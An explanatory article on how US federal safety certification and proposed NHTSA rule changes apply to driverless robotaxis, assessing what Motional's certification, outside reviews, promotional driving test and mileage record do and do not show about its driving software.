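NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but testers would use another method to apply the brakes. Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* reported the following month that the agency had removed the requirement, but NHTSA had only published a proposal, and it later extended the comment period by 30 days. As Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) advised manufacturers, the existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect.

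The steering wheel is a less direct problem. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending requirements for one, but gave no timetable. None of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption is mainly about steering. The wheel comes up in requirements such as the lighting standard's rule that turn signals cancel when the driver turns the wheel back. The accelerator is even less of a problem. Truck Parts & Service's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026) reported that NHTSA had confirmed the standards have never required one.

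NHTSA has proposed further amendments on gear selection, wipers and defrosters, and tire placards. It also plans to revise the standards for controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes these changes.

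Congress could also raise the cap on exempt vehicles. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reported in March on a bill sponsored by Representative Brett Guthrie that would raise it from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. The new cap would hardly constrain anyone, since it would be many times the size of Waymo's fleet.

Tesla has already begun producing its Cybercab, and Axios expects the company to certify the vehicle itself instead of applying for an exemption. If Tesla puts Cybercabs without pedals into service before the brake rule is final, NHTSA could make the same objection it made to Zoox, though it may not be eager to enforce a requirement it has proposed dropping.

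These changes would considerably shrink the IONIQ 5's regulatory advantage. Under the new standards, Zoox and Tesla could certify vehicles without manual controls and build as many as they liked, as Hyundai already can with the IONIQ 5. The IONIQ 5 never had this advantage over Waymo's existing fleet, which also has steering wheels. The advantage has also been worth little to Motional so far, because Motional runs only a handful of driverless cars and would not come close to a limit of 2,500 a year.

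The changes would also do little to make the IONIQ 5 cheaper. NHTSA specified in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that vehicles with manual controls would keep all the existing brake requirements, so Hyundai would still have to fit a brake pedal. Nobody presses the pedal during a driverless ride, but an employee can use it when driving the car back to the depot.

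## What certification leaves unproved about the driving system

Federal certification does not show that the autonomous technology is sophisticated. Motional explained why in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2021), which opens with a letter from Iagnemma. The company wrote that government standards "do not address hazards specifically associated with more complex technologies" such as driverless systems. The Department of Transportation encourages developers to publish these self-assessments because it has no rules for the driving itself. Yet in November 2023, according to Motional, Iagnemma called the certification a testament to the sophistication of the autonomous technology, among other things.

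### Brakes and the decision to brake

When a pedestrian steps off the curb in front of the robotaxi, the software has to detect a shape, recognize it as a person, predict that the person will keep walking and command the brakes in time. The federal brake standard covers only the braking that follows. A tester brakes from a set speed on a test track, and the car passes if it stops within a set distance.

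NHTSA confirmed this division in June 2026, when it proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that whether a car brakes appropriately in a given driving scenario is "an independent question".

FMVSS No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, comes close to being an exception because it will require new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians ahead of them. It had no part in the 2023 certification, and large carmakers do not have to comply until September 2029. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 2031 because 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Even a car that passed would have demonstrated only an emergency stop,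 and might still be unable to merge, yield at a crosswalk or follow a police officer's hand signals.

Certification removes some hazards. If another driver runs a red light and hits the robotaxi, the belts and airbags protect the passenger regardless of how well the software drives. Reliable brakes and stability control also help the car do what the software commands, which a home-made prototype might not. But certification doesn't help when the software makes a wrong decision in a car that is working perfectly, and the airbags don't protect pedestrians.

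Waymo has had this kind of failure with cars that were originally certified. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

NHTSA can oversee driving competence by investigating bad driving as a possible safety defect. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, but only after crashes in Texas had raised doubts about how the company's cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to partly blocked lanes.

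### A federal driving test is still only a plan

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for public comment on how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving. Six years later, the White House budget office (OMB) lists a planned NHTSA rule on the subject as still at the "prerule" stage, with a first request for comment scheduled for October 2026. According to that entry, "there is no uniform approach" to assessing automated vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reported only that work on performance requirements had begun.

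NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning the driving skills a car must have, and a repeatable test for each. Morrison, its administrator, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to Nam, Hyundai's chair, Chung Euisun, gave reporters a similar timeline, saying that NHTSA and the research firm J.D. Power would begin evaluating self-driving cars in two to two and a half years.

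Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Self-certification depends on manufacturers being able to determine this. But a fixed set of tests covers only the situations its designers thought to include, and developers can tune their software to pass them.

The main alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use. It can address situations that no standard test includes, but someone has to judge whether the argument is sound, and no official in the United States does that before a car goes on sale.

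This disagreement has already come up over a United Nations regulation for automated driving. After NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, replied that the draft's safety-case requirements had to be compatible with the American system. The UN body approved the regulation in June with American support, but Covington notes that it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rule. That month NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for overseeing automated vehicles, after companies' comments suggested that few would join. Federal law currently requires neither a driving test nor a safety case for automated vehicles, though a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for them.

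Nevada does not examine the car on the road either. Its law allows a car to operate without a human driver if the car can obey the state's traffic laws and bring itself to a safe stop when the driving system fails. The state relies on the company's word that the car can obey those laws. A company testing such cars must also show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond. The taxi regulator sets conditions such as inspections and crash reporting, but does not require a driving test.

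### Motional's case for its own driving

In the absence of an official test, Motional has made its own argument. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes a safety case with three "pillars":

- "Operate with Responsibility" covers management, training, maintenance and the handling of incidents.
- "Architect for Resilience" covers hardware and software that stay safe after a fault or a cyberattack.
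- "Drive with Competency" is the claim that the car can handle traffic at least as well as a competent human driver.

Certification and the IONIQ 5's duplicate brakes and steering support the claim about resilience, but Iagnemma's inference depends on the claim about competency, which only testing can support.

Motional tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Some of its simulations are wholly synthetic, which lets engineers repeat situations too dangerous or rare to test on the street. Others replay events that cars recorded on the road to find out what new software would have done. Every major software release goes through what Motional calls 15 years' worth of simulated driving. That could mean 2.6 million miles if the simulated car never stops and averages 20 miles an hour, or about 200,000 miles if it covers the distance a typical American drives each year. Either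 way, the result depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

On closed courses, Motional stages difficult situations with a real car and checks whether its simulator predicted the car's behavior correctly. On public roads, the car meets situations nobody thought to stage, and Motional uses these to estimate whether unknown hazards are rare enough. That is the right question for a driverless car, and the method is sound, but Motional has published only the method and not the results. It also doesn't give the pass marks or explain how it measures a competent human driver, so outsiders can't check its most important claim.

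Motional's Safety Review Board, a group of leaders from across the company, decides whether to deploy. The board approves safety cases and can refuse a software release, a hardware change or a new service. It also decides whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. Employees can report an urgent danger through a "Red Button" process, which may lead the company to ground a car or the whole fleet.

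The board's members work for the company whose product they judge, and their power to refuse approval is useful only if they are willing to use it against the company's commercial interests. Motional delayed its public driverless launch from 2023 to 2026, which is consistent with a board that would not approve an unready system, though money problems contributed to the delay.

### What TÜV SÜD examined

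Motional has also voluntarily used an outside assessor, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which pointed out that American law does not require an independent assessment before driverless tests.

TÜV SÜD spent 18 months assessing Motional's earlier robotaxis and issued a permit for driverless tests on defined routes in Las Vegas. It examined vehicle safety, cybersecurity and functional safety, which covers the dangers caused by malfunctions. Its permit service includes trials of driving functions on real and simulated roads, so the assessors probably did look at some driving. However, Motional (2022) described their work as a review of safety designs, test results, training procedures and the team's qualifications. TÜV SÜD also assumed that a safety steward in the front passenger seat would be able to stop the car, so the permit did not establish that the cars could carry the public with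 no employee on board.

In April 2022 Motional hired TÜV SÜD again, this time to assess the IONIQ 5. The assessors were to review processes, system designs and data, focusing on safety architecture, functional safety and cybersecurity. Such a review can find a bad backup system or a careless test procedure, but it does not measure how often the car misjudges a cyclist.

AiSeek reports that Motional's safety-case program was also reviewed before the 2026 launch. TÜV SÜD compared the program with a recommended practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which Motional participates. TÜV SÜD judged how Motional constructs its argument, but a company can follow a good procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion about its software.

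### A perfect score and five stars

The driving test that Hyundai filmed in Las Vegas in March 2024 did assess the car's driving. The examiner, Kandice Jones, had 25 years' experience and was certified by the Department of Motor Vehicles. She sat in the front passenger seat and said she used the same criteria as for a human. According to KED Global, she graded speed, lane changes, lane keeping, left turns, complete stops and reaction time. The film shows the car on the Strip and in the suburbs.

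Hyundai was unlikely to release a promotional film in which the car failed, but even an independent test of this kind would be weak evidence. A license test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. A teenager who stops properly at a stop sign will almost certainly recognize a child in a Halloween costume, so the examiner doesn't need to test for that. Software can perform ordinary maneuvers flawlessly and still fail at something a person would find obvious.

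A short test also can't reliably detect rare errors. A car that made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles would be far too unsafe to put on the road, but it would finish a 10-mile test without making one about 99 times out of 100.

The robotaxi's publicity also cites a five-star rating from NHTSA and a Top Safety Pick+ award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Both ratings are for the consumer IONIQ 5, and Motional's self-assessment correctly attributes the award to the base vehicle. NHTSA's stars summarize crash tests and rollover resistance. The institute also tests whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, but it tested the driver-assistance system Hyundai sells to private buyers, not Motional's software. The ratings are good evidence that the body and restraints protect people in a crash, as long as the robotaxi's added equipment hasn't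 changed that.

### Two million miles

Motional's most direct evidence about the driving is its record. In the 2026 self-assessment, it claims more than 2 million autonomous miles, across several generations of vehicle, without an at-fault incident. It had already claimed more than 2 million miles in April 2022, so the true total is probably much higher now.

A clean record puts an upper limit on the rate at which a system causes crashes. Suppose the system causes *r* crashes per mile on average, and that one crash does not make another more likely. The chance that it drives *N* miles without causing any is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A clean record over *N* miles therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*N*. For 2 million miles, that limit is 1.5 at-fault crashes per million miles, or one every 670,000 miles. The true rate could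 be much lower, but we can't tell from the record alone.

Driving 2 million miles without causing a crash is respectable evidence that a system can avoid causing ordinary collisions. Americans have about 6 million police-reported crashes a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. If one driver is at fault in each, an average driver would cause nearly four crashes in 2 million miles and would have only about a 2 percent chance of causing none.

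Motional has driven too few miles to establish much about its rate of deaths. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and its estimates for 2025 are slightly lower. Motional's upper bound equals 150 per 100 million miles, or 125 times the 2024 rate. To show a rate below 1.2 with the same confidence, Motional would need about 250 million miles without a death, and more if one occurred. Twenty robotaxis each driving 100 miles a day would need more than 340 years to cover that distance. The national rate includes highways, which Motional's service avoids, so a fair comparison would use the rate on similar city streets and might require more or fewer miles.

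The calculation also treats all 2 million miles as evidence about the car now in service, which is too generous to Motional. A safety operator was at the wheel for most of those miles. When an operator brakes in time to prevent a collision, the clean record reflects the operator's driving as well as the software's. Motional also reports more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, but AiSeek notes that the company has not disclosed how many of those were driven with nobody in the car.

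The software has also changed. According to Major, Motional had moved to its Large Driving Models by July 2025. In January 2026, Hyundai was still describing a transition to end-to-end software, in which a single trained system handles most of the work from sensing to driving. Miles from 2019 are evidence of Motional's experience and test procedures, but they provide little evidence of how the current software drives.

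"At fault" also covers far fewer crashes than "involved". If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, the police will usually blame the driver behind, even though a good driver would not have braked for the bag. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is more useful because it requires companies to report certain crashes regardless of who caused them. In 2025 the agency amended the order to drop some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, but it still covers most of what companies previously had to report. NHTSA publishes the reports by company, so anyone can look up Motional's. However, the reports do not include miles driven, and without Motional's driverless mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars.

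Waymo has published crash data for the 127 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through September 2025, about 60 times the total mileage Motional claims for all its cars. Waymo reported roughly 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. These results are evidence about Waymo's software and don't show how safe Motional's is, although Motional cites its peers' results as a sign of progress across the industry.
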